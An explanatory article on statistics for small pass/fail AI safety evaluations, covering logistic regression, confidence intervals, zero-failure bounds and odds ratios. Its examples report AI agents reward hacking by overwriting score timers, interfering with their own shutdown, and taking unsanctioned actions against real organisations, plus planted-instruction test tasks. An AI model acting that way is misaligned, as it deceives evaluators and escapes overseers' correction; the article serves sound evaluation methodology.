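# Statistical uncertainty in small pass/fail safety evaluations

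## What a small pass/fail safety evaluation is and how logistic regression describes it

In a pass/fail safety evaluation, researchers put an AI system through a set of scenarios and record, for each attempt, whether it did a particular unsafe thing, such as leaking a password, tampering with a shutdown script or cheating on a score. Each scored attempt is one trial, coded 1 if the system did the unsafe thing (a failure) and 0 if it did not (a pass). The resulting data are a column of ones and zeros, often only a few dozen of them, and a record of the conditions under which each trial ran. Analysts commonly use logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes/no outcomes, to relate the outcomes to the conditions.

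In many current evaluations the system is an agent, a language model that can call tools, such as a file reader or a browser, and works through a task over many steps. Somebody has to decide beforehand which behaviour counts as a failure. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of government institutes did this. When a user asked for something harmful, the agent passed only if it refused outright, so carrying out even part of the request was a fail. Other tasks were harmless but involved a file with a malicious instruction planted in it. In these, the agent failed if it either followed the planted instruction or refused the harmless task. A "fail" in that exercise can therefore mean either unsafe or unhelpful behaviour, and an analyst who wanted the rate of unsafe acts alone would have to recode the results.

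### Why there are only a few dozen trials

Agent runs are slow and expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to see whether models could break into it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At that rate, 40 runs done one after another would take 71 days and cost about $17,000. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI started 12 runs with that model and lost one to an infrastructure fault. An earlier, smaller AISI test, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, gave Anthropic's model ten attempts at a 32-step attack, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of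 text a model reads and writes). The model completed the attack in three of them. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues designed the statistical software in *HiBayES* (2025) for evaluations this small, with fewer than 20 data points.

Scenarios can be scarce too. Seah and colleagues found few public datasets suited to agents, and each dataset they used supplied 4 to 28 tasks for a given risk. Physical testing can also limit the number of trials. Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes an experiment in which a language model controlled a robot dog and sometimes interfered with its own shutdown. The model failed 52 of 100 trials in simulation and 3 of only 10 on the real robot.

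Grading can also be expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that a benchmark with very high-quality labels costs so much to build that it often has only tens to hundreds of examples per task. The paper cites a set of 510 annotated contracts that needed law students and experienced attorneys and cost around $2 million.

### Two real sets of counts

In June 2025, the evaluator METR published one example, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It counts the runs in which a model cheated to get its score, for instance by overwriting the timer that measured its program's speed. To find such runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR staff picked out suspiciously high scores from OpenAI's o3 model and read those runs by hand. They could have missed cheating that did not raise the score much, so the counts are better read as a minimum.

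In the other example, from July 2026, AISI gave seven models a cyber challenge with open internet access, over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 in a single run and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, so the remaining nine runs were Mythos 5's. Pass/fail coding counts a run with several harmful actions as a single 1.

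| Source | Group of runs | Failures | Runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Optimize a Kernel | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| METR | Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 12 | 28 | 43% |
| METR | Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| AISI | Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 3% |
| AISI | Five other models together | 0 | 44 | 0% |

### Three questions to ask of the same data

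The simplest question is how often the system fails. The answer is a single rate, such as 9 in 43 for Mythos 5, and calculating it doesn't require regression.

An analyst may instead want to know whether the failure rate differs between conditions. METR tried several wordings of a prompt on a task where the model tended to cheat, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints the results. The model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when simply asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to "reward hack", and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. That last instruction seems unlikely to have encouraged cheating, so some of the spread may be due to chance, and the analyst has to judge how much.

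The hardest question is which of several features predicts failure when they all vary at once. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied this for 12 features of a scenario, including whether the AI had a goal that conflicted with its users' and whether someone had threatened to replace it. They fitted logistic regressions to more than 600,000 samples from 23 language models.

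AISI's counts show that Mythos 5 failed more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in that test. But in some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. How much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the faulty prompt is a separate question from which model failed more often, though the two are easy to confuse. It involves two features, and there are only ten failures to answer it.

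### The 40-run example

The following invented dataset is small enough to check by hand. An evaluator runs one AI agent 40 times through scenarios that each offer a chance to take an unauthorised action. In 20 runs, the evaluator states in the instructions that a human will review the agent's actions, and the agent fails in 3 of them. In the other 20, the instructions do not mention human review, and the agent fails in 8. Whether the instructions mention human review is the predictor, a recorded feature of the trial that may help explain the outcome. Järviniemi and colleagues varied nearly the same feature, which they called "Action Oversight".

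| Condition | Failures | Passes | Failure rate | Odds of failure | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed (x = 1) | 8 | 12 | 40% | 8/12 = 0.667 | −0.41 |
| Reviewed (x = 0) | 3 | 17 | 15% | 3/17 = 0.176 | −1.73 |

The last two columns show the odds and log-odds of failure, which logistic regression uses. The odds are the probability of failure divided by the probability of a pass. For the unreviewed runs that is 0.40/0.60, or two failures for every three passes. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

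Logistic regression adds effects on the log-odds scale because adding them directly to a probability can push it below 0 or above 1. Suppose dropping the review sentence adds 25 percentage points to the failure rate and two other changes add 40 points each. Starting from 15%, all three changes together would give a failure rate of 120%. Odds have no upper limit, and log-odds have no limit in either direction, so any sum on the log-odds scale converts back into a possible probability.

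### The model and its likelihood

Let p be the probability of failure, and let x be 1 for an unreviewed run and 0 for a reviewed one. The logistic model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x

Here b₀, the intercept, is the log-odds of failure in reviewed runs, since the second term vanishes when x is 0. The slope b₁ is the amount to add for an unreviewed run. Solving for p gives the same model in terms of probability:

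p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b₀ − b₁x))

Each additional predictor adds a term to the sum. Järviniemi and colleagues used an equation of this form, with 12 terms instead of one.

To fit the model is to choose b₀ and b₁, and the usual method starts from the likelihood. This is the probability that the model, with given values of b₀ and b₁, assigns to exactly the outcomes that occurred. A trial that failed contributes p and a trial that passed contributes 1 − p. Write p₀ for the failure probability in reviewed runs and p₁ for the one in unreviewed runs. Multiplying the contributions of all 40 trials gives

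L = p₀³ (1 − p₀)¹⁷ × p₁⁸ (1 − p₁)¹²

Multiplying is correct only if the trials are independent, which repeated runs of one scenario often are not. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the values that make L as large as possible. For the reviewed half, the first two factors multiply to about 0.000117 if p₀ is 25% and about 0.000213, nearly twice as much, if p₀ is 15%. Both numbers are tiny because each is the probability of one exact sequence of results, and only their relative size matters.

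Calculus finds the peak. It is easier to work with the logarithm of L, which peaks at the same place, and whose reviewed part is 3 log p₀ + 17 log(1 − p₀). Setting its slope to zero gives

3/p₀ = 17/(1 − p₀), and so p₀ = 3/20

The same steps give p₁ = 8/20. The two fitted probabilities equal the observed failure rates, 15% and 40%. The model has two adjustable numbers, so it can match both rates exactly, provided neither is 0% or 100%.

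The coefficients follow from the table. The intercept b₀ is log(3/17), or −1.73. The intercept and slope together must equal log(8/12), or −0.41. Subtracting one from the other,

b₁ = log(8/12) − log(3/17) = log[(8 × 17) / (12 × 3)] = log 3.78 = 1.33

A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the slope is the log of the odds ratio, which is the odds of failure in unreviewed runs divided by the odds in reviewed runs. Software usually prints the slope, 1.33, and raising e to that power gives the odds ratio, 3.78.

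With one yes/no predictor, then, logistic regression gives only results that could be worked out on a calculator. It becomes useful when there are more features. Twelve yes/no features make 4,096 possible combinations, far more than any small evaluation could try, but a model that adds their effects on the log-odds scale describes all of them with 13 numbers. This model assumes that each feature shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the others are. Its fitted rates can therefore differ from the observed ones, and the computer finds the peak of the likelihood by improving its estimates step by step.

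### Standard errors, intervals, priors and p-values

The slope of 1.33 is an estimate from one set of 40 runs, and another 40 would give a different number. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one repetition to the next. For a single rate p, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of trials. With 8 failures in 20 runs, it is 0.11, so the observed rate of 40% could easily have come out near 30% or 50% without any change in the agent.

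A 95% confidence interval is a range made by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Any particular interval either contains the true value or does not, but people very often misread the 95% as the probability that it does. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that some common methods capture the true value well under 95% of the time when trials are few.

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, which is the statement most readers want. Calculating one requires a prior, a description of how plausible each possible value was before the data came in. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives an updated distribution of plausibility, and the interval covers 95% of it. One simple prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. This has the same effect on the estimate as adding one imaginary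 failure and one imaginary pass, so for the unreviewed runs the average of the updated distribution is 9/22, or 41%, instead of 40%. A mild prior hardly matters in a study with 600,000 samples, but with 20 runs a prior that strongly favoured low failure rates could change the answer a good deal, which is a reason to state it.

A p-value measures something narrower, which is how often chance would produce a result at least as extreme as this one if the conditions did not really differ. If the review sentence had no effect, the same 11 failures would have happened anyway, and chance alone would have decided which runs they fell in. Of all the ways to place 11 failures among 40 runs, 15.5% give a split of 8 to 3 or a more lopsided one, in either direction, so Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.155. The likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit two separate rates and one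 shared rate, gives 0.07. Both tests are respectable, and they differ this much because there are so few trials.

Neither number is the probability that review makes no difference. A large p-value also does not show that two conditions are alike, and Luettgau and colleagues describe such a result as inconclusive.

### The trials run and the situations beyond them

The agent failed 25 percentage points more often in the unreviewed runs. As a description of those 40 runs, that difference has no margin of error. Uncertainty arises when somebody uses the runs to make a claim about anything else, and the amount depends on what the claim is about.

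*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes between how well a model performs on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and how well it would perform across the wider universe of similar questions. The intervals for the second are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not across the wider universe. The same distinction applies to failure rates. More runs of the same scenarios would reduce the uncertainty about those scenarios, but would do little to show whether the agent behaves the same way in others.

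Zero Energy is an extreme case. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, which is strong evidence about that network, but it is only one network. It had no cloud services and no security team watching it, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. According to Help Net Security, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. AISI similarly said of its July incident that it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other contexts.

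The standard errors from a logistic regression alone don't show whether the result applies beyond the scenarios tested. The 40 rows of data don't record how the evaluator chose those scenarios. If they were a random sample from a larger collection, the analyst can extend the conclusion to that collection using a model that allows for differences between scenarios. If the evaluator wrote them by hand, perhaps adjusting them until the agent began to fail, any argument for applying the result to other situations has to depend on how closely they resemble the ones tested.

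## What a few dozen trials can say about one failure rate

In the 40-run example, the agent failed 3 of its 20 reviewed runs. The simplest logistic regression for those runs has an intercept and no predictors:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀

This model assumes that every run has the same probability of failure. The fitted b₀ is again −1.73, which corresponds to the observed failure rate of 15% (3 failures in 20 runs). It is harder to determine which other failure rates could plausibly have produced this result.

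Regression software usually reports a Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error of b₀ is √(1/3 + 1/17) = 0.63, so the interval runs from −2.96 to −0.51 on the log-odds scale, or from 4.9% to 37.6% as a failure rate. Several papers on AI evaluation instead apply the same formula directly to the failure rate, which causes most of the problems described below.

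### Five ways to calculate the interval

Write n for the number of trials, s for the number of failures, p̂ for the observed rate s/n, and z for 1.96. Applied directly to the rate, the Wald interval is

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 3 in 20 this is 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.080, or −0.6% to 30.6%. The lower limit is impossible.

The Wald formula calculates the standard error as though the observed 15% were the true rate. Edwin Wilson's method, from 1927, takes each candidate rate p in turn and keeps it if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that p itself implies. The limits are the two values of p at which (p̂ − p)² = z² p(1 − p)/n. Solving that quadratic equation gives

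[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 failures in 20 trials, this gives 0.206 ± 0.154, or 5.2% to 36.0%. The centre is 21% instead of 15% because the formula shifts it just as adding 3.84 imaginary trials, half of them failures, would.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities and no normal approximation. Its upper limit is the rate at which 3 or fewer failures in 20 would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which 3 or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. In symbols, with C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, the upper limit p solves

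Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summing k from 0 to s

and the lower limit solves the same equation with k running from s to n. The answers are 3.2% and 37.9%.

A convenient prior for a Bayesian interval is the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the rates from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Updating a Beta(a, b) prior gives Beta(a + s, b + n − s). The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, gives Beta(4, 18), whose middle 95% runs from 5.4% to 36.3%. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. It gives Beta(3.5, 17.5), whose middle 95% runs from 4.4% to 34.9%.

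| Method | 3 failures in 20 | 0 failures in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald, on the rate | −0.6% to 30.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wald, on the log-odds | 4.9% to 37.6% | no interval |
| Wilson | 5.2% to 36.0% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.2% to 37.9% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 5.4% to 36.3% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 4.4% to 34.9% | 0.0% to 11.7% |

With 3 failures, the choice between the last four methods hardly matters, because all of them give a range for the agent's failure rate from about one in twenty to more than one in three. For the unreviewed runs, with 8 failures in 20, the Wilson interval is 22% to 61%. The overlap between these two ranges is a poor test of whether the conditions differ. Comparing them requires a separate interval for the difference in failure rates.

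### How the Wald interval fails

With no failures, p̂ is 0, the square root is 0, and the interval has no width. An evaluator who used this interval after 20 clean runs would report complete certainty that the agent never fails. The log-odds scale gives no finite estimate, because log(0/20) is minus infinity.

The interval also extends below 0 whenever the observed failure rate is nonzero but under z²/(n + z²). For 20 trials that threshold is 16.1%, so 1, 2 or 3 failures give a negative lower limit. By symmetry, 17, 18 or 19 failures push the upper limit past 100%. So of the 21 possible results in 20 trials, 8 give an interval that includes impossible values or has no width, and these include the results a safety evaluator hopes to see, 0 to 3 failures. Cutting the interval off at 0 removes the negative values but doesn't correct an upper limit that is too low. Bowyer and colleagues found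 both defects in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

To measure how often each method's interval contains the true rate, they simulated evaluations where they knew that rate. They drew 100 rates uniformly at random from 0% to 100%. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), or 80,000 datasets in total, and they repeated this five times with different random seeds. Besides the Wald, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and uniform-prior intervals, they tested the bootstrap, which resamples the observed trials thousands of times and measures how much the rate varies.

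The Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than they should. Even with 100 trials, a nominal 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals contained it about as often as stated at every sample size, and the Clopper–Pearson interval contained it more often than stated.

The Wald interval does so badly in the smallest samples because it has zero width whenever all trials pass or all fail. If every true rate is equally likely, every failure count from 0 to n is equally likely too, so 2 in every n + 1 datasets are all passes or all failures. The interval misses the true rate in all of these, so its average coverage is at most 50% with 3 trials, 82% with 10 and 94% with 30.

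This design favors the Bayesian method because the simulated rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees that its credible intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues checked how much this mattered by rerunning the simulation with true rates clustered around 50%, 83% and 17%. The credible intervals were then too wide in small samples, though the problem shrank fairly quickly with more data. The 17% case is closest to a typical safety evaluation, where an interval that is somewhat too wide is tolerable.

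### A second set of simulations

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested more methods while building evalstats, a Python package that chooses an interval automatically. Arawjo fixed the true pass rate at 12 values from 2% to 98% and simulated 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. The table gives the results for 95% intervals on pass/fail data, with widths in percentage points.

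| Method | Average coverage | Coverage with 15 trials | Worst case | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 69.4% | 16.6% | 18.3 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 96.3% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

Wald's worst-case coverage is about what one should expect when the true failure rate is near 0% or 100%. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% gets through 15 trials without a failure 74% of the time, and each time the Wald interval is the single point 0%, which excludes the true rate. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results, where extreme rates were less common. Wald's coverage rose to 90.6% there, and Wilson's was 95.8%.

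evalstats uses Wilson by default for a single pass/fail rate. Jeffreys did very slightly better on a score that combines width and coverage, and Arawjo passed over it because it is Bayesian and the package is otherwise mostly frequentist. An evaluator who prefers Jeffreys loses nothing that matters.

The package also reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says the simulations only loosely informed this cutoff, and the reasons given for it concern false positives in hypothesis tests and corrections for automated graders. The single-rate results don't suggest that the Wilson interval becomes unreliable below 15 items. For example, Palisade Research's robot dog interfered with its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials, which gives a Wilson interval of 11% to 60%. That range is wide, but it is more informative than no interval at all.

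### The dispute over exact intervals

Clopper–Pearson is the only method in these tables whose interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, which is why statisticians call it exact. They have argued for decades about whether the guarantee is worth the extra width.

The argument over interval methods exists because failures come in whole numbers. Twenty trials have only 21 possible results, so a method can produce only 21 intervals, and its coverage jumps each time the true rate crosses the end of one of them. No ordinary method can have exactly 95% coverage at every true rate. A method can either keep coverage at or above 95% at every rate, which makes its average higher than 95%, or average about 95% and fall below that at some rates.

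Bowyer and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson overly conservative and recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval. They cite a 1998 paper by Agresti and Coull whose title begins "Approximate is better than 'exact'", and a result of Thulin's that explains the extra width. For 3 failures in 20 trials, the uniform-prior interval takes both limits from Beta(4, 18), which includes one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass. Clopper–Pearson takes its lower limit from Beta(3, 18), which omits the imaginary failure, and its upper limit from Beta(4, 17), which omits the imaginary pass. Both changes widen the interval. In Arawjo's simulations, Clopper–Pearson was about 10% wider than Wilson. Because width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, using Clopper–Pearson is equivalent to discarding roughly one trial in six, which matters when a single agent run can take 42 hours.

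The Wilson interval can contain the true failure rate much less often than the intended 95% of the time. With 20 trials and a true rate of 0.88%, it does so only 84% of the time. All of these misses overstate the failure rate, because even one failure in 20 puts the lower limit at 0.89%, just above the true rate. An upper limit below the true rate is the more serious error for safety. For 20 trials and true rates below one half, this happens at most about 4% of the time, against an intended 2.5%.

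The Wilson method is therefore a good choice for describing a result. When someone will rely on a claim that the failure rate is below some limit, the exact method is the better choice, because its error rate stays within the stated level whatever the true failure rate is. Chandrahas (2026) provides both methods in *evalci* and warns that they assume independent trials.

### Zero failures

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open, set this equal to 5% and solve:

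(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 clean trials the answer is 9.5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 = −3.00. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It gives 10% for 30 trials. For 20 trials it gives 15%, compared with an exact answer of 13.9%. The approximation is always slightly too high.

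These are one-sided limits, with the whole 5% chance of error on one side. Software that prints a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on each side and gives an upper limit of 11.6% for 0 in 30. Both numbers are correct, and a report has to state which one it uses.

The formula also works backwards, to find how many trials an evaluator needs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
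|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A few dozen clean trials can thus rule out a failure rate of 10%, and sometimes 5%. Ruling out 1% takes 299 clean trials, and if even one fails, 299 are no longer enough. An agent whose true failure rate is 0.5%, half that limit, has only a 22% chance of completing all 299 without a failure.

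In AISI's July 2026 incident, five of the seven models had no harmful runs in a total of 44, so the 95% upper limit on their combined rate is 6.6%. The limit for any one of those models is much higher, at 28% if each had about nine runs. The same calculation gives a lower limit when a system does something every time. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network on all 12 runs, so the 95% lower limit on its success rate on that network is 0.05^(1/12), or 78%.

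An unsafe model can pass a small evaluation without a single failure. In a 30-trial evaluation, this happens 74% of the time for a model with a 1% failure rate and 21% of the time for one with a 5% rate. Kaur made the same calculation for eight published test suites. Seven were large enough to detect a 1% failure rate reliably, but none was large enough to do so for a 0.1% rate. A model with a 0.1% rate would show no failures 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, and 12% of the time on the largest suite, which has 2,100 items.

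Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift a reader's belief between two failure rates, one half the other. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the clean result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. For 30 clean trials and rates of 10% and 5%, the ratio is (0.90/0.95)³⁰ = 0.20, so a reader who thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower by five to one. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.86, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate. Kaur calculates that in this second case it takes 138 clean trials to halve the odds of the higher rate and 458 to cut them to a tenth.

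If a harm occurs at a rate below about 0.0014% and the evaluator can run at most 100,000 prompts, even a result with no failures cannot halve the odds. Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence in such cases instead of asking for bigger benchmarks, which seems right. An evaluator limited to 40 runs reaches the same limit at rates of a few percent.

### Testing whether a capability is absent

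Developers and regulators often need to decide whether a model's rate of dangerous behaviour is below some threshold. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator fixes a threshold p₀ and a number of trials, then assumes that the true rate is p₀ or higher. The evaluator may conclude that the rate is below p₀ only if the observed number of failures or fewer would be improbable under that assumption.

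With a threshold of 10%, a model with no failures in 30 trials passes, because that result would happen only 4.2% of the time if the true failure rate were 10%, which is under the usual 5% cutoff. A model with one failure in 40 trials does not pass, because one or no failures would happen 8.0% of the time at that rate. The exact version of this test always agrees with the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, so the model passes when the upper limit is at or below the threshold.

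The same paper derives power curves, which give the probability that a model with a given true failure rate passes. If passing requires no failures in 29 trials, a model with a true failure rate of 2% passes only 56% of the time. Twenty trials have no power against a 10% threshold, because a model with a 10% failure rate would still get through all 20 without a failure 12% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported a dangerous capability as absent were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The models tested may well lack the capability, but the evaluations had too few trials to support a claim that strong.

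A proposed sequential version saves trials by weighing the evidence after each one and stopping as soon as there is enough. When the capability is absent, it gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. It builds on the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose an evaluator uses that test to compare a failure rate of 10% with a rate of 2%. A clean trial is 0.98/0.90 = 1.09 times as likely under the lower rate, and a failure is five times as likely under the higher one. The evaluator starts at 1, multiplies by 1.09 for each clean trial, divides by 5 for each failure, and concludes that the rate is below 10% if the result reaches 20. If the true rate is 10% or more, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

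The sequential rule takes 36 trials if there are no failures, and each failure takes about 19 more passes to offset. A fixed plan of 61 trials that allows at most two failures would pass a model with a true failure rate of 2% about 88% of the time. Under the sequential rule, the same model would finish at trial 36 nearly half the time.

An evaluator running a fixed test must not change the plan when the test goes badly. Suppose the plan requires 29 trials with no failures, but one trial fails, and the evaluator extends the test to 46 trials because the table above allows one failure at that size. For a model with a true failure rate of 10%, the option to extend raises the probability of a false all-clear from 4.7% to 7.2%.

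Testing for several capabilities at once raises the chance of at least one false all-clear. The simplest remedy in the paper is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% allowed chance of a false all-clear by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities and a 10% threshold, the evaluator needs 51 clean trials per capability instead of 29. The paper also covers the Simes correction, which is less strict.

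### Clean records on multi-step tasks

So far a trial has meant one complete attempt. For long tasks that an agent almost never completes, evaluators sometimes prepare a starting point at each of several milestones and test the agent from there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) derives what a record of no successes in these tests implies about an agent that keeps trying after deployment. Its example has ten runs at each of four milestones, 40 in all, and the agent never gets past any milestone.

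If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts at single steps before its chance of finishing the dangerous task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. That number drops to 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

An agent that keeps its progress needs far fewer attempts to have the same chance of completing four milestones as an agent that always starts over. This calculation assumes the same completion rate at every milestone. Forty runs with no completions are compatible with a rate of up to 8.8%, because (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is 2.5%. At that rate, an agent that always starts over needs four completions in a row, which has a probability of about 6 in 100,000 from any given starting point. There are 166 possible starting points in 169 attempts, so its total chance is at most about 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four completions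 in total, and its chance of getting them is 0.8% in 10 attempts and slightly more than 1% in 11.

The same 40 results therefore support very different claims, depending on how the deployed system handles a failed step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that the agent does no better from situations it reaches on its own than from the prepared ones, and the test runs cannot be used to check that assumption.

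## What an odds ratio means

In the 40-run example, the agent failed 8 of 20 unreviewed runs and 3 of 20 reviewed ones. There are three common ways to compare those rates.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | (8/12) ÷ (3/17) | 3.78 |
| Risk ratio | 40% ÷ 15% | 2.67 |
| Risk difference | 40% − 15% | 25 percentage points |

The risk ratio means that the agent failed 2.67 times as often when the instructions did not mention review. The risk difference means that it failed 25 more times per 100 runs. The odds ratio means that the odds of failure were 3.78 times as high, which is the hardest of the three to explain because few readers think in odds.

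### Why "3.78 times as likely to fail" is wrong

Describing an odds ratio of 3.78 as "3.78 times as likely to fail" is wrong because "likely" refers to probability. At 3.78 times the reviewed failure rate of 15%, the unreviewed rate would be 57%, or about 11 failures in 20 runs, but there were 8. If the reviewed rate had been 30%, the same reading would imply an impossible failure rate of 113%.

An exact formula links the two ratios. With p₀ for the failure rate in reviewed runs and p₁ for the rate in unreviewed runs,

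odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)

In the example this is 2.67 × 0.85/0.60 = 3.78. When failures are rare in both conditions, both pass rates are close to 100% and their ratio is close to 1, so the odds ratio nearly equals the risk ratio. A rise from 1% to 2.67%, for instance, has an odds ratio of 2.71. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) gives the usual rule of thumb that the approximation is good when the outcome occurs less than about 10% of the time. The outcome must be that rare in both conditions. If the rate rises from 5% to 40%, the risk ratio is 8 and the odds ratio is 12.7. Whenever the two differ, the odds ratio is further from 1, so reading it as a risk ratio exaggerates the effect.

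People have long misread odds ratios in medicine as risk ratios. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites a survey that found this mistake in 26% of 151 obstetrics and gynaecology studies, and another that found it in 23% of obesity studies. Knol and colleagues describe a newspaper report that Black people and women with chest pain were "40% less likely" to be referred for a heart procedure. The study behind it had an odds ratio of 0.6, but the actual reduction was 7%.

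One trial that Knol and colleagues reviewed was about as large as a small safety evaluation. It tested whether the way an ampule's label expressed the drug's concentration affected whether doctors got the dose wrong. With one label, 11 of 14 doctors made an error, and with the other, 3 of 14 did. The published odds ratio was 13.4, and the risk ratio was 3.7.

Readers can still misread a carefully worded odds ratio. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* points out that they naturally turn "2.7 times the odds" into "2.7 times as likely", even where the risk ratio is 1.45. Printing the two failure rates next to the odds ratio is a better safeguard than careful wording.

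### The same odds ratio at different starting rates

To apply an odds ratio to a starting rate, convert the rate to odds, multiply, and convert back. In one step,

p₁ = OR × p₀ / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

A rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by an odds ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 99, which is a rate of 4/103, or 3.9%. A rate of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 1, a rate of 80%.

| Starting failure rate | Rate after an odds ratio of 4 | Risk ratio | Risk difference (points) |
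|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 17.4% | 3.5 | 12.4 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 30 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 30 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 1.1 | 7.3 |

An odds ratio of 4 can raise a failure rate by at most 33 percentage points, from one third to two thirds. The increase approaches zero as the starting rate approaches 0% or 100%. Readers therefore need the starting rate as well as the odds ratio to tell how many extra failures to expect.

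### The case for odds ratios

Järviniemi and colleagues, mostly at AISI, chose to use odds ratios. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the AI down. For each sample, they set 12 features independently and at random. Six were "strategic" features, such as a threat to replace the model, which should matter to a system pursuing a goal. The other six, such as the calendar date, should matter less. Another language model judged whether the unsanctioned act had happened. When they pooled the 23 models and the workplaces, their regression gave each pairing of model and workplace its own intercept but assumed that a feature had the same effect on the log-odds in every pairing.

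They study changes in the failure rate rather than the rate itself because the rate depends so much on how researchers built the scenario. Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown. It might have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers might have found a prompt that could make it do almost anything. Removing the threat of shutdown and measuring what changes helps separate the two explanations.

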